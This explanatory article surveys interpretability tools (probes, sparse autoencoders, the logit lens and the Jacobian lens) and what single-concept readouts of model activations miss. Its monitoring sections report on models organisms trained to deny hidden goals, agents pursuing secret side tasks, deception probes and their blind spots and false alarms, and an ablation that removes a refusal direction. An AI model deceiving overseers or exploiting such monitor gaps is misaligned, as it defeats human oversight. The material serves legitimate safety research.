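# What single-concept readouts of a language model's internals miss

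## How researchers read concepts from a model's activations

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to learn how it produces its outputs. In a large language model, those numbers form vectors, which are long lists of values that the model computes anew for each piece of text. People can't read these vectors directly, so researchers have built tools to translate them into understandable terms. Many of these tools are single-concept readouts, which describe a vector as a list of separate concepts, such as "spider", "French" or "deception", or as a set of scores for them. Safety researchers would like to use these readouts to monitor AI systems, because a model's text can look harmless when the computation behind it is not.

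### From a sentence to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Given the fragment "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a good model continues with "8". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are the words, parts of words or symbols in its vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, and rarer ones are split into several. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and splits "autoregressive" after its third letter.

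The model then replaces each token with a vector, which in the largest version of GPT-2 has 1,600 numbers. From here on the process is a running sum, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out. Each position in the text has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A layer does so in two steps:

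- x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)
- x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

The attention step moves information between positions, so the vector at the final "is" can receive information from "animal" and "webs". The feedforward step works on one position at a time. It compares the vector with a large set of learned patterns and adds another vector to it for each match.

An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one position. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, so the fragment produces 528 activations if each of its eleven words is one token. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the activation at "is" with each vector in the unembedding matrix, a table that contains one vector for every token in the vocabulary. A dot product multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds up the results. This gives each token a score, and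 a standard formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The word "spider" appears in neither the fragment nor the answer. A model that outputs "8" may have worked out "spider" along the way, or it may have learned a shortcut from "webs" and "legs" to the number. The text is the same in both cases, so researchers have to look at the activations to tell them apart.

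### Concepts as directions

Researchers usually can't find a concept such as "spider" by looking for a single number in the network that goes up when spiders are the topic. For example, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a small language model in which one neuron (a single value inside a feedforward step) was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

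Most researchers now assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a vector in the same space as the activations, and that the concept's strength is how far an activation extends along it. A feature is a direction, or a small group of directions, that stands for something the model represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard form, in which an activation with two features present is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the features' directions and x₁ and x₂ are their strengths. The best-known illustration comes from older work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen".

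If all directions had to be at right angles, a space of 1,600 dimensions could hold only 1,600 features, far too few for everything a language model can write about. Superposition is the hypothesis that models store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. A simplified example in two dimensions has three features at equal angles around a circle: "spider" at (1, 0), "French" at (−0.5, 0.87) and "question" at (−0.5, −0.87). Each feature is read by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction.

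| Features present, each at strength 1 | Activation | "spider" reads | "French" reads | "question" reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spider | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| spider and French | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works well when one feature is present, because the two false readings are negative and a network can remove them by setting negative numbers to zero. When two features are present, each reads at half its true strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present.

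Superposition therefore helps only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, so the bad rows of the table seldom occur. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to squeeze five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored more than two and tolerated the interference. A real model has thousands of dimensions, which leave much more room for nearly perpendicular directions, but the experiment used toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues are careful about which findings they extend to real models. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate a weak claim, that some concepts are directions, from a strong one, that all of them are. The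 weak claim has plenty of support, but the strong one is false for at least some models.

### Probes, dictionaries and lenses

A linear probe tests for one concept that a researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher collects activations from two sets of texts, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fits a direction u and an offset b so that the score u·h + b is high for activations h from one set and low for those from the other. The score is a single number, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) used such probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones, with more than 90% accuracy in the best cases but only chance-level accuracy in models of 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers then removed the direction they had found, searched for another that still worked, and repeated this. They found between 20 and nearly 100 such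 directions, depending on the model, so "the deception direction" is a misnomer. A probe also measures only its own concept, so researchers have no score for sabotage unless someone has built a probe for it.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. An SAE is a small separate network that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) describes sampling activations from the model, training the dictionary on them, and then interpreting its features. For an activation z, the SAE computes a nonnegative strength hᵢ for each feature and adds up the features weighted by these strengths to give a reconstruction ẑ. Training minimises ‖z − ẑ‖² + α·Σhᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction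 error, some of which always remains, and the second pushes most strengths to zero, with a weight α that the researcher sets. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) used this method to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. For each activation, the SAE outputs a short list of active features and their strengths, but the features are initially numbered directions without names.

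Another language model names each entry by reading the text fragments that activate it most and writing a description, such as "legal clauses". A further model can test the description by using it to predict where the entry will be active. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that in the pioneering attempt, on the neurons of GPT-2 XL, about 1,000 of 307,200 descriptions scored 0.8 or better on a scale from 0 to 1. Neurons mix topics, so dictionary entries should be easier to describe, but a label is still a guess about what an entry stands for. The dictionary also depends on its training text. Sharkey and colleagues cite SAEs trained on chat transcripts that had a good entry for refusing a harmful request, while SAEs trained on ordinary web-style text did not.

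The logit lens needs no training. In *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020) took the table that GPT-2 uses to turn its last activation into token scores and applied it to activations from earlier layers, which gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary at each layer. Very early layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right grammatical type, and the layers after that gave increasingly good guesses. After "model with 175", for instance, intermediate layers favoured "million". The method works because each layer only adds to the residual stream, which tends to keep a direction's meaning stable from one layer to the next but does not guarantee this. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show a passage on which the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

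### Finding a concept and showing that the model uses it

Suppose a probe finds "spider" in the activations at "is". The model may use that information to produce "8", or it may reach "8" through a shortcut that doesn't use it. Probe accuracy cannot distinguish these cases because it measures a correlation between activations and labels, and Ferrando and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of more than that. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by changing the activation, running the remaining layers, and checking whether the output changes.

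Ablation removes a direction from a model's activations. If u is a vector of length one in that direction, ablation replaces each activation h with h − (h·u)u, which has no component along u. In one well-known case, researchers computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting a chat model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. When they removed this direction throughout the network, the model stopped refusing. This is much better evidence than a probe score because it shows that the direction affects the model's behaviour.

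A swap exchanges the strengths of two concepts' directions in an activation and leaves everything else alone, which allows a more specific prediction. For example, if an activation contains "spider" at strength 3 and "ant" at strength 0.2, the swap sets "spider" to 0.2 and "ant" to 3. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the prompt about webs, using directions from the Jacobian lens, a newer relative of the logit lens. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. The "spider" direction might contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves, over a set of similar prompts. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier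 in the network than swaps of the answer, as expected if the model works out the animal first and the number of legs afterwards.

Interventions can also mislead. In superposition, removing one feature weakens others whose directions overlap with it. In the two-dimensional example, ablating "spider" from an activation that contains only "French" lowers the reading for "French" from 1 to 0.75. A crude edit can also push the model into a state that no real text would produce, so that it fails for reasons unrelated to the concept. Later parts of a network sometimes compensate for a removed component, so the output stays the same even though the model normally uses that component.

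### Watching the readout

A monitor built on these tools would run alongside a deployed model, check the readout for concepts such as deception, sabotage or awareness of being in a test, and raise an alarm when one appears. The operator would find it reassuring when there is no alarm. Such monitors are appealing largely because the alternative, having another model read the text, has drawbacks. Powerful text monitors are expensive, and the most informative text, the model's written reasoning, does not always reflect what produced the answer.

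To test a monitor, researchers need models whose faults they know, so they train a model to have a particular fault and call the result a model organism. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used two model organisms that both deny having a certain hidden goal, though only one has it. Their denials are worded the same, so a reader can't tell from the text which one is false. A probe on the activations caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones.

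The same probes also did well at monitoring AI agents with secret side tasks. On a test called SHADE-Arena, the best probe scored a randomly chosen bad step higher than a randomly chosen innocent one 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agents' visible actions. These probes are larger than linear probes, read many layers and tokens at once, and were trained on 163,016 transcripts.

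So alarms can be informative, even if some are false. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that simple deception probes also fire on honest answers, and that one general-purpose probe gained much less than probes matched to particular types of deception. An operator can investigate a false alarm and discard it, but has nothing to investigate when there is no alarm. The absence of an alarm is reassuring only if the readout would have registered the concept had it been there, and the good results above are little evidence of this for kinds of fault the researchers didn't have in mind. For example, the probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues are meant to catch false statements, not statements that are true but misleading.

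The original logit lens post contains a harmless example of a readout missing a concept that the model was using. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that contains the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. The model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, yet the lens ranked the word low at that position until the very last layers. GPT-2 had the information all along, since it went on to use it. A further plot suggested that part of the information was at the position of the first "plasma", where the word kept an unusually high rank through the layers without being the top guess. Someone who looked only at the top-ranked words at the position of the prediction would have concluded, for most of the layers, that plasma played no part in the computation. The information was at another position, too far down the list, or in a form that the lens does not translate. To treat an empty readout as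 evidence that a model is not being deceptive, one has to know what else could have left it empty.

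## How the Jacobian lens turns an activation into a list of words

The logit lens applies a model's output table to every layer unchanged, so it can miss information that an earlier layer holds in a different form. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, converts the activation before applying the table. Anthropic published the method in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. To find the conversion for each layer, Gurnee and colleagues measured how small changes to activations at that layer affect what the model goes on to write. Like the logit lens, the J-lens ranks the whole vocabulary. The two rankings are almost the same in the last few layers but differ in the middle of the network, where a model works out concepts such as "spider".

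### From small changes to a ranking

The activation at layer ℓ and position t is a list of d numbers. Adding a tiny amount to one of them shifts the final activation at that position and, because attention carries information forward, at later positions too. The Jacobian is a d-by-d table whose entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th final number per unit of change in the j-th number at layer ℓ. Each pair of positions t and t′, with t′ at or after t, has its own table.

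Gurnee and colleagues build and use the lens as follows:

1. They run the model on 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, from text similar to its training data.
2. They compute the Jacobians by backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies the gradients for training. This takes one backward pass for each of the d numbers.
3. They average the Jacobians over both positions and all the prompts, which leaves one matrix per layer: J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t.
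4. To read an activation h_ℓ from a new text, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last steps: lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, and "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before unembedding. The single matrix J_ℓ replaces all the layers after ℓ. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula would be the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, "final" means the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.

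Fitting the lens takes the most compute, but it is done only once per model. After that, each readout takes one matrix multiplication per layer. Even the fitting can require few prompts. On Sonnet 4.5, a lens fitted on ten prompts beat the older lenses. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* documents a lens fitted on 250 prompts for an open model of about 950 billion parameters.

### What the average keeps

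A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes effects specific to that prompt with the model's general tendency to output a word. In the sentence about webs, a small push along the "spider" direction makes "8" more likely because a number of legs comes next. In a fairy tale, the same push might favour "crawled". Across many texts, though, the push also makes the word "spider" itself slightly more likely, either immediately or later in the text. The lens is meant to capture this general tendency.

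Averaging separates the two. Suppose the push raises the score of "8" by 0.9 in only one prompt out of a thousand, but raises the score of "spider" by 0.2 in 400 of them. The averages are 0.0009 for "8" and 0.08 for "spider", so the direction counts towards "spider" almost ninety times as strongly as towards "8". The prompts don't have to mention spiders, because a derivative measures what a push would do whatever the text is about.

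Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how a disposition to say a word differs from an urge to say it at once. They told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to report any it noticed. They then added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" to the activations on the user's message. In most trials, the model named the planted word. In the "lightning" example, it did so only at the point in its answer where it had to name the thought.

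Counting effects on later positions matters a great deal. Versions of the J-lens that count only the present position are just mildly better than the logit lens at finding intermediate concepts. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind whom Anthropic asked for a public review, explains why in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model looks up "basketball" as soon as it reaches "Jordan". The word is quite likely to come soon but very unlikely to come next, so a readout that considers only the next token is unlikely to show it.

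A minority of position pairs also dominates the average, as Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, a study of the open model Qwen3-8B. Many of the strong pairs link a position to itself or a close neighbour, and others involve a few positions that influence much of the text or are influenced by much of it. Yan and colleagues rebuilt the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs and scored it by counting the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept was among the top ten words. Averaged over six tasks, the score rose from 18.7 to 22.1. It stayed about the same on two-hop questions, so the weak pairs seem to add noise for only some kinds of concept.

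### The J-space

At each layer, every token has a J-lens vector, which is the token's row in the product W_U J_ℓ. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the dot product of this vector with the activation. A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so the vectors overlap, and a weighted sum of enough of them can usually produce any activation. If the J-space were defined as every weighted sum of J-lens vectors, it would therefore include the whole activation space.

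Gurnee and colleagues add two restrictions. A point belongs to the J-space if it is a sum of at most k J-lens vectors, with k usually no more than 25, and if none of the weights is negative:

J-space = { Σ a_w v_w, over at most k tokens w, with every a_w ≥ 0 }

The J-space is a large collection of cones, one for each choice of k words, that meet at the origin. It is not a subspace in the linear algebra sense, because a subspace contains the sum of any two of its points and every multiple of each point, including negative ones. Adding two points in the J-space can give a point outside it, since a point that needs 25 words plus another that needs 25 different words can give one that needs 50. Multiplying a point by −1 usually takes it outside too, because all its weights become negative.

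Suppose the three directions in the two-dimensional example of superposition are (1, 0) for "spider", (−0.5, 0.87) for "French" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "question", and k is 1. The J-space is then three half-lines from the origin. An activation with "spider" at strength 2.5 and "French" at strength 1 is the point (2, 0.87), which is on none of them. The nearest point of the J-space is (2, 0), twice the "spider" vector. The remainder, (0, 0.87), counts as outside the J-space even though it comes from "French". With k set to 2, the cones fill the whole plane and there is no remainder. What falls inside the J-space therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of k, although combinations of 25 words still cover very little of a space with thousands of dimensions.

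A search procedure called gradient pursuit approximates a real activation by picking J-lens vectors one at a time and adjusting their weights. The result leaves most of the activation's variance unexplained. The words it picks are usually less repetitive than those at the top of the ranking, where near-synonyms appear together because their vectors overlap.

### Reading "spider" and writing "ant"

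On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, the J-lens shows the unwritten word "spider" in the intermediate layers of Sonnet 4.5. To swap it for "ant", Gurnee and colleagues put the J-lens vectors for the two words side by side in a matrix V and compute c = V⁺h. V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds the strengths of the two vectors jointly, so that their overlap doesn't count twice. The edited activation is

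h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ exchanges the two strengths. With the earlier strengths of 3 and 0.2, this subtracts 2.8 times the "spider" vector and adds 2.8 times the "ant" vector. Gurnee and colleagues made this edit at every position to change the answer from 8 to 6.

The same procedure works when the model plans ahead. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens shows "fight" before the model starts the next line, which it ends with "coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" makes the line end with "morning light", so the edit also changes the word before the rhyme. In arithmetic, the lens can show several steps in order. When the larger model Opus 4.5 is given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top entry in the readout is 21 at first, 42 about eight percent of the network's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers.

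These are selected examples. For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues wrote 50 two-hop prompts, in which the model must find an unstated intermediate before answering. They swapped each intermediate for a random one of the same kind and counted the swap as a success only if the model's first choice became the answer that fits the replacement. Swaps succeeded on 54% of prompts for Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and on 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

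An edit that only disrupted the model would rarely produce the one answer that fits the replacement, so these rates are strong evidence that the J-lens often finds directions the model computes with. When an edit fails, the model may have taken another route to the answer, or the J-lens vector may have captured only part of its representation of the intermediate. A related experiment applied the same swap, such as "France" for "China", to questions about capitals, languages and continents. The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Most failures involved concepts that had barely appeared in the lens to begin with.

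### Why the tuned lens skips to the answer

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens also corrects each layer before reading it, but researchers train the correction to match the model's final prediction. To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediates: two-hop facts, word associations, antonyms and similar questions in other languages, arithmetic, planned rhymes, and the correct spelling of a mistyped word. A lens counted as recovering an intermediate if the word was among its top k tokens at any layer. The score combined results across many values of k, and a lens that always ranked the intermediate first would get 1.

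The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-hop facts and associations and large for the other four. The tuned lens scored lowest overall and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes. A prompt about the colour of Mars shows the difference. From earlier to later layers, the J-lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 (on a scale from 0 to 100) it gives fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onwards.

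Because the tuned lens is trained to predict, it can learn to output "red" when activations that contain "Mars" in such a question nearly always lead to "red", even at a layer where the model has not worked out the answer yet. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens hardly uses the activation, and most of its advantage over the logit lens comes from a learned constant that is the same for every text. Of the three lenses, the tuned lens was the best at predicting the next token and the J-lens was the worst.

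Nanda explains the contrast using regression, which fits the best straight line through many examples. In a simplified case, suppose that the strength of "Mars" is either 0 or 3 in every text, and that later layers add nothing to "red" when that strength is below 1, add 4 when it is above 2, and add a gradually increasing amount in between. A regression line through the two groups of texts rises by 1.33 in "red" for each unit of "Mars". The Jacobian measures the slope at the activations themselves. A small change at 0 or 3 has no effect on "red", so the average slope is zero and "red" does not appear in the readout. "Mars" still appears, as long as the residual stream carries it forward roughly in proportion.

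However, Yan and colleagues show that if activations followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), the average Jacobian would exactly equal the slope of a least-squares regression. In the example, some texts would then have "Mars" at strengths between 1 and 2, where the slope is steep, raising the average slope to match the fitted line's. The J-lens would still differ from a tuned lens, because this regression predicts the average of the present and later final activations, while the tuned lens predicts the next token. But the protection against skipping ahead depends on how activations are distributed. Where they spread across a threshold, the J-lens can also pick up conclusions the model hasn't reached yet.

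### Replications on open models

Anthropic ran its tests on its own models, which outsiders can't examine in the same way. Nanda saw an advance draft and repeated many of the tests with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Their lens used 25 prompts. The typing-error test worked, and the multilingual test worked both for reading concepts and for changing the output. Scores on the association test looked poor, but related words ranked well above unrelated ones, and Nanda counts this as a success. The rhyme and arithmetic tests failed.

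For two-hop facts, swapping the answers worked better than swapping the intermediates throughout, whereas on Sonnet 4.5 the intermediates had mattered first. This weakened a result that had initially looked like a modest success. Nanda suspects the test questions are too easy to need an intermediate step, in which case the test can't detect one. The directions for "France" and "Paris" may share a general "Frenchness". If so, swapping one partly swaps the other, and a model can combine "Frenchness" with "capital city" without thinking of France first.

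Nanda attributes the failures on rhymes and arithmetic to a possible error in the replication or to the weaker model. For arithmetic, *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against the second explanation. It tested whether lenses could recover partial results and pending operations in expressions such as (2 + 3) × 4. On Qwen3.5-27B, a close relative of Nanda's model, the logit lens had these among its top ten tokens 34.1% of the time, averaged over the layers, compared with only 12.1% for the J-lens. So a model of this kind and size does hold the information in a form that the cruder logit lens can read, and the J-lens itself looks like the problem in this case.

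Their wider comparison is the most extensive independent test of the two lenses on known intermediates. It covers two-hop facts, other languages, typing errors, arithmetic, and calculations the model does while copying an unrelated sentence. The figures are again the percentage of cases in which the concept was in the top ten.

| Model | Two-hop facts, logit lens | Two-hop facts, J-lens | Five-task average, logit lens | Five-task average, J-lens |
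|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.8 | 11.5 | 13.8 | 9.4 |
| OLMo3-7B | 5.5 | 18.4 | 16.3 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.3 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 23.2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 14.2 | 20.1 | 23.0 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14.0 | 30.9 | 21.6 | 20.9 |

The J-lens wins on two-hop facts in every model, sometimes by a factor of two or three, but it wins on the average of all five tasks in only two of the five models. This is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's result, where the J-lens had one of its smallest leads on two-hop facts and large leads on arithmetic and typing errors. Model size doesn't explain the differences in the average, since the J-lens loses at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and wins at 7 and 9 billion.

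The scoring could explain part of the difference. Anthropic counted a concept as recovered if it appeared at any layer, while an average over layers favours a lens that shows the concept at more of them. But Banayeeanzade and colleagues also recorded the first layer at which each concept appeared, and the J-lens did worse than the logit lens by that measure too on four of the five models. The J-lens's advantage on intermediate concepts seems to hold up well for facts and to depend on the model for other material, in ways nobody has explained yet.

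Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested their own lens, iLens, which had a higher average score than the J-lens for all five models. iLens runs the chosen activation through the model's actual remaining layers but blocks attention to other positions. It tends to find concepts earlier in the network. The J-lens may be missing concepts in early layers, but the remaining layers also do more than translate the activation into words. For example, they could retrieve "basketball" from "Jordan", and the readout would then include a word that the activation did not yet contain.

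Smaller models give a similar mixture. *JLence*, a reproduction on four Qwen and Gemma models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, used a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. "Paris" ranked high in the J-lens many layers before it did in the logit lens in all four models, but a lens that skips ahead to the answer would also show "Paris" early. "France", the intermediate step, is better evidence. It was the top word at layer 6 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and among the top few from layer 25 of 42 in the largest model.

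Swapping "France" for "China" then changed the capital, language, continent and currency together, as intended. The swap should not change answers about Germany, and in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model it didn't. But in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model the probability of "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008, and in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model the capital of Germany became Beijing. In these two models, the vector for "France" evidently stands for something broader, perhaps "European country". The weakness is in the vectors, and model size alone doesn't explain it, since it appears at 1.5 and 9 billion parameters but not at 7. A successful swap can therefore give the right answer without having isolated the concept that the researcher named.

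### The failure on GPT-2

The most negative result comes from an independent test on the two smallest versions of GPT-2, with 124 and 355 million parameters. The tester checked how highly the J-lens and the logit lens each ranked the token the model was about to predict. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. Using 150 text sequences instead of 30 made no real difference.

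The J-lens does poorly on this measure even where it works. On Sonnet 4.5, it also agreed with the model's next-token prediction less than the logit lens did through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider that an advantage, since a lens that shows the output hides the steps before it. A fair test on GPT-2 would look for known intermediate steps in questions that such a small model can answer. Improvement is also hard to show on GPT-2 because the logit lens works unusually well on it, as Belrose and colleagues had noted.

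Two other findings are harder to dismiss. The J-lens also did worse at predicting the next five tokens, although it is built from effects on later positions. And when the tester left out the first 32 positions of each sequence, the J-lens's typical rank for the right token in early layers improved from about 8,300 to about 400. A few extreme activations near the start of a text had evidently been distorting the average, which is a weakness of the method, at least in this model. Nanda's team dropped the first four positions for the same reason, but on Sonnet 4.5 leaving out early positions made no meaningful difference. The result of the main comparison still mostly reflects a problem with the test, and it remains unclear whether very small models have intermediates for a J-lens to find.

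### Unreadable entries and false alarms

Even on the models where the J-lens works best, some readouts make no sense. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, they are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers lack content that the model could put into words or the lens fails to read it. Both may be true. Yan and colleagues found on Qwen3-8B that the error of the straight-line approximation grows with distance from the output, which suggests that the lens is at least partly at fault. But the model itself also changes at about the depth where the readouts start to make sense. Gurnee and colleagues fed Sonnet 4.5 artificial blends of two country names and tracked the activations without using the J-lens. The activations varied smoothly with the blend up to about layer 38, and after that they jumped to one country or the other.

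Unintelligible entries also turn up in the later layers. They could be noise from the averaging, traces of concepts that have no single-token name, or real content the reader doesn't recognise. Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how common each is. Nanda's team found a probable example of unrecognised content. At the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,", the lens on Qwen showed Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean", and shortly afterwards "song" or "poem". The same tokens appeared on crossword clues, puns and gibberish. When the team pushed the activations away from these tokens, the model more often failed to identify a sentence as a pun or a passage as verse. Someone who didn't read Chinese, or who looked at only one readout, could easily have dismissed the tokens as noise.

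False alarms are the opposite problem. Nanda expects many of them, both from errors in the lens and from people misreading it, and would like more data on how often they occur. One cause is that a ranking always has a word at the top, even if the activation contains nothing that the vocabulary can express. Another is that related words rise in the ranking together. For example, after Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark" in a list, its readout included "whale", "ocean" and "submarine".

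A third source is the mention of a concept in the prompt, even in an instruction to ignore it. Gurnee and colleagues asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about some topic, and in other trials told them to ignore the topic. The topic appeared in the readout less often when models were told to ignore it than when they were told to think about it, but more often than when they were given neither instruction. Simply mentioning a concept could bring it up almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it. A safety monitor that watches for "deception" could therefore raise an alarm because the system prompt tells the model not to deceive anyone.

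## How much internal activity the readouts account for

A tool can return a sensible list of words that describes only a little of an activation. Researchers measure how much the tool captures by rebuilding the activation from the tool's directions and checking how much is left over. For the J-lens on Sonnet 4.5, about 90% or more is left over. SAEs leave much less, because researchers train them to rebuild activations. But the amount left over doesn't show how much of the relevant computation a tool can read. On some tasks, the small part the J-lens can read has most of the effect, and an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well while missing most of the model's features.

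### Rebuilding an activation from words

Suppose a tool describes an activation h as a sum of its directions, ĥ. The variance explained is

1 − ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h‖²,

where ‖h‖² is the squared length of h. Researchers average this over many activations. They often subtract the average activation first, so that whatever is the same in every text doesn't count. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation was (2, 0.87) and the nearest point that used only "spider" was (2, 0). The activation's squared length is 4.76 and the leftover's is 0.76, so "spider" alone explains 84% of the variance.

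The share of activity explained depends on how many words the procedure may use, since enough words can rebuild almost any activation, even if the model was using none of them. A larger vocabulary also improves the best match found by chance. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, a random direction explains 0.06% of a vector's variance on average. The best of 50,257 random directions, one for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, would explain about 1%, and the procedure can then pick another.

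*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses random directions as a control. Gurnee and colleagues added J-lens vectors to the reconstruction one at a time, stopped when the next one improved it by less than random directions did, and called the number of vectors at that point the occupancy. In the layers where the lens works, the median occupancy is about 25. At the five layers where they measured the variance explained, that many vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions did.

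Wang and Reid (2026) wrote their own version of the procedure for *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, because Anthropic had not released one, and ran it on three open models. Two of them, Huginn and Ouro, are looped transformers, which send activations through the same layers several times instead of through a longer stack of different layers.

| What the researchers decomposed | Model | J-lens vectors used | Variance explained |
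|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activations | Sonnet 4.5 | about 25 | at most 10%, after subtracting the control |
| Vectors for single concepts | Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 6–7% (median) |
| Vectors for the intermediate step in two-hop questions | Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | roughly 10–15% |
| Ordinary activations | Qwen3.6-27B | 50 | 4.3% |
| Ordinary activations | Huginn, 3.5B | 50 | 10.2% |
| Ordinary activations | Ouro, 2.6B | 50 | 21.5% |

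The figures for ordinary activations are not strictly comparable. Wang and Reid's figures include any share due to chance. They also started from the raw activations, so anything that is the same in every text counts against the lens. But the J-lens leaves more than 90% of the variance unread even in the single-concept vectors, which are differences from an average and so should contain mainly what is specific to the concept.

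The cut-off at 25 suits some models better than others. The first 25 vectors supply 91% of what 50 supply on Qwen, but 78% on Ouro and only 63% on Huginn, and the curve never levels off at a natural stopping point. Occupancy also counts vectors rather than concepts, so one broad concept can be counted several times if several vectors jointly represent it, and a concept without a token of its own may not be counted at all.

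The procedure also picks words where they explain almost none of the internal activity. When Wang and Reid asked Qwen what the largest land animal eats, the procedure filled its list even in the first 20 layers, and only the tiny weights showed how little the words explained. An operator who saw the words without their weights could think they explained much more.

### Counting features instead of variance

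Gurnee and colleagues also estimated coverage by counting features. They took an SAE dictionary of about a million features, passed each feature's direction through the J-lens, and checked whether a few words stood out from the rest of the vocabulary. They measured this with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme and the others are close together. A feature for numeric constraints and ranges scored 20.9, and its top words were forms of "limit" in several languages. A feature for the first digit of a page range in a citation scored 0.5, and one for the loop variable in a countdown loop scored 0.3. The top words for these two were unrelated to what the features respond to.

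Some features score highly only because they make the model output a particular word immediately. After excluding these, Gurnee and colleagues found that the share of dictionary features aligned with the J-space varied by layer and peaked at about 15%. So at every layer, at least about 85% of the features have no short description in J-lens words.

Many of these features track syntax and formatting, which a safety monitor can usually ignore. But the test can't distinguish a feature with no meaning worth naming from one whose meaning needs a phrase, because both can give a flat spread of scores. The share of features also differs from the share of activity. Features in the J-space activate more strongly than average, but less often in the later part of the network. The count also depends on the SAE, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that one SAE feature may mix readable and unreadable content.

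### Layers with almost nothing to read

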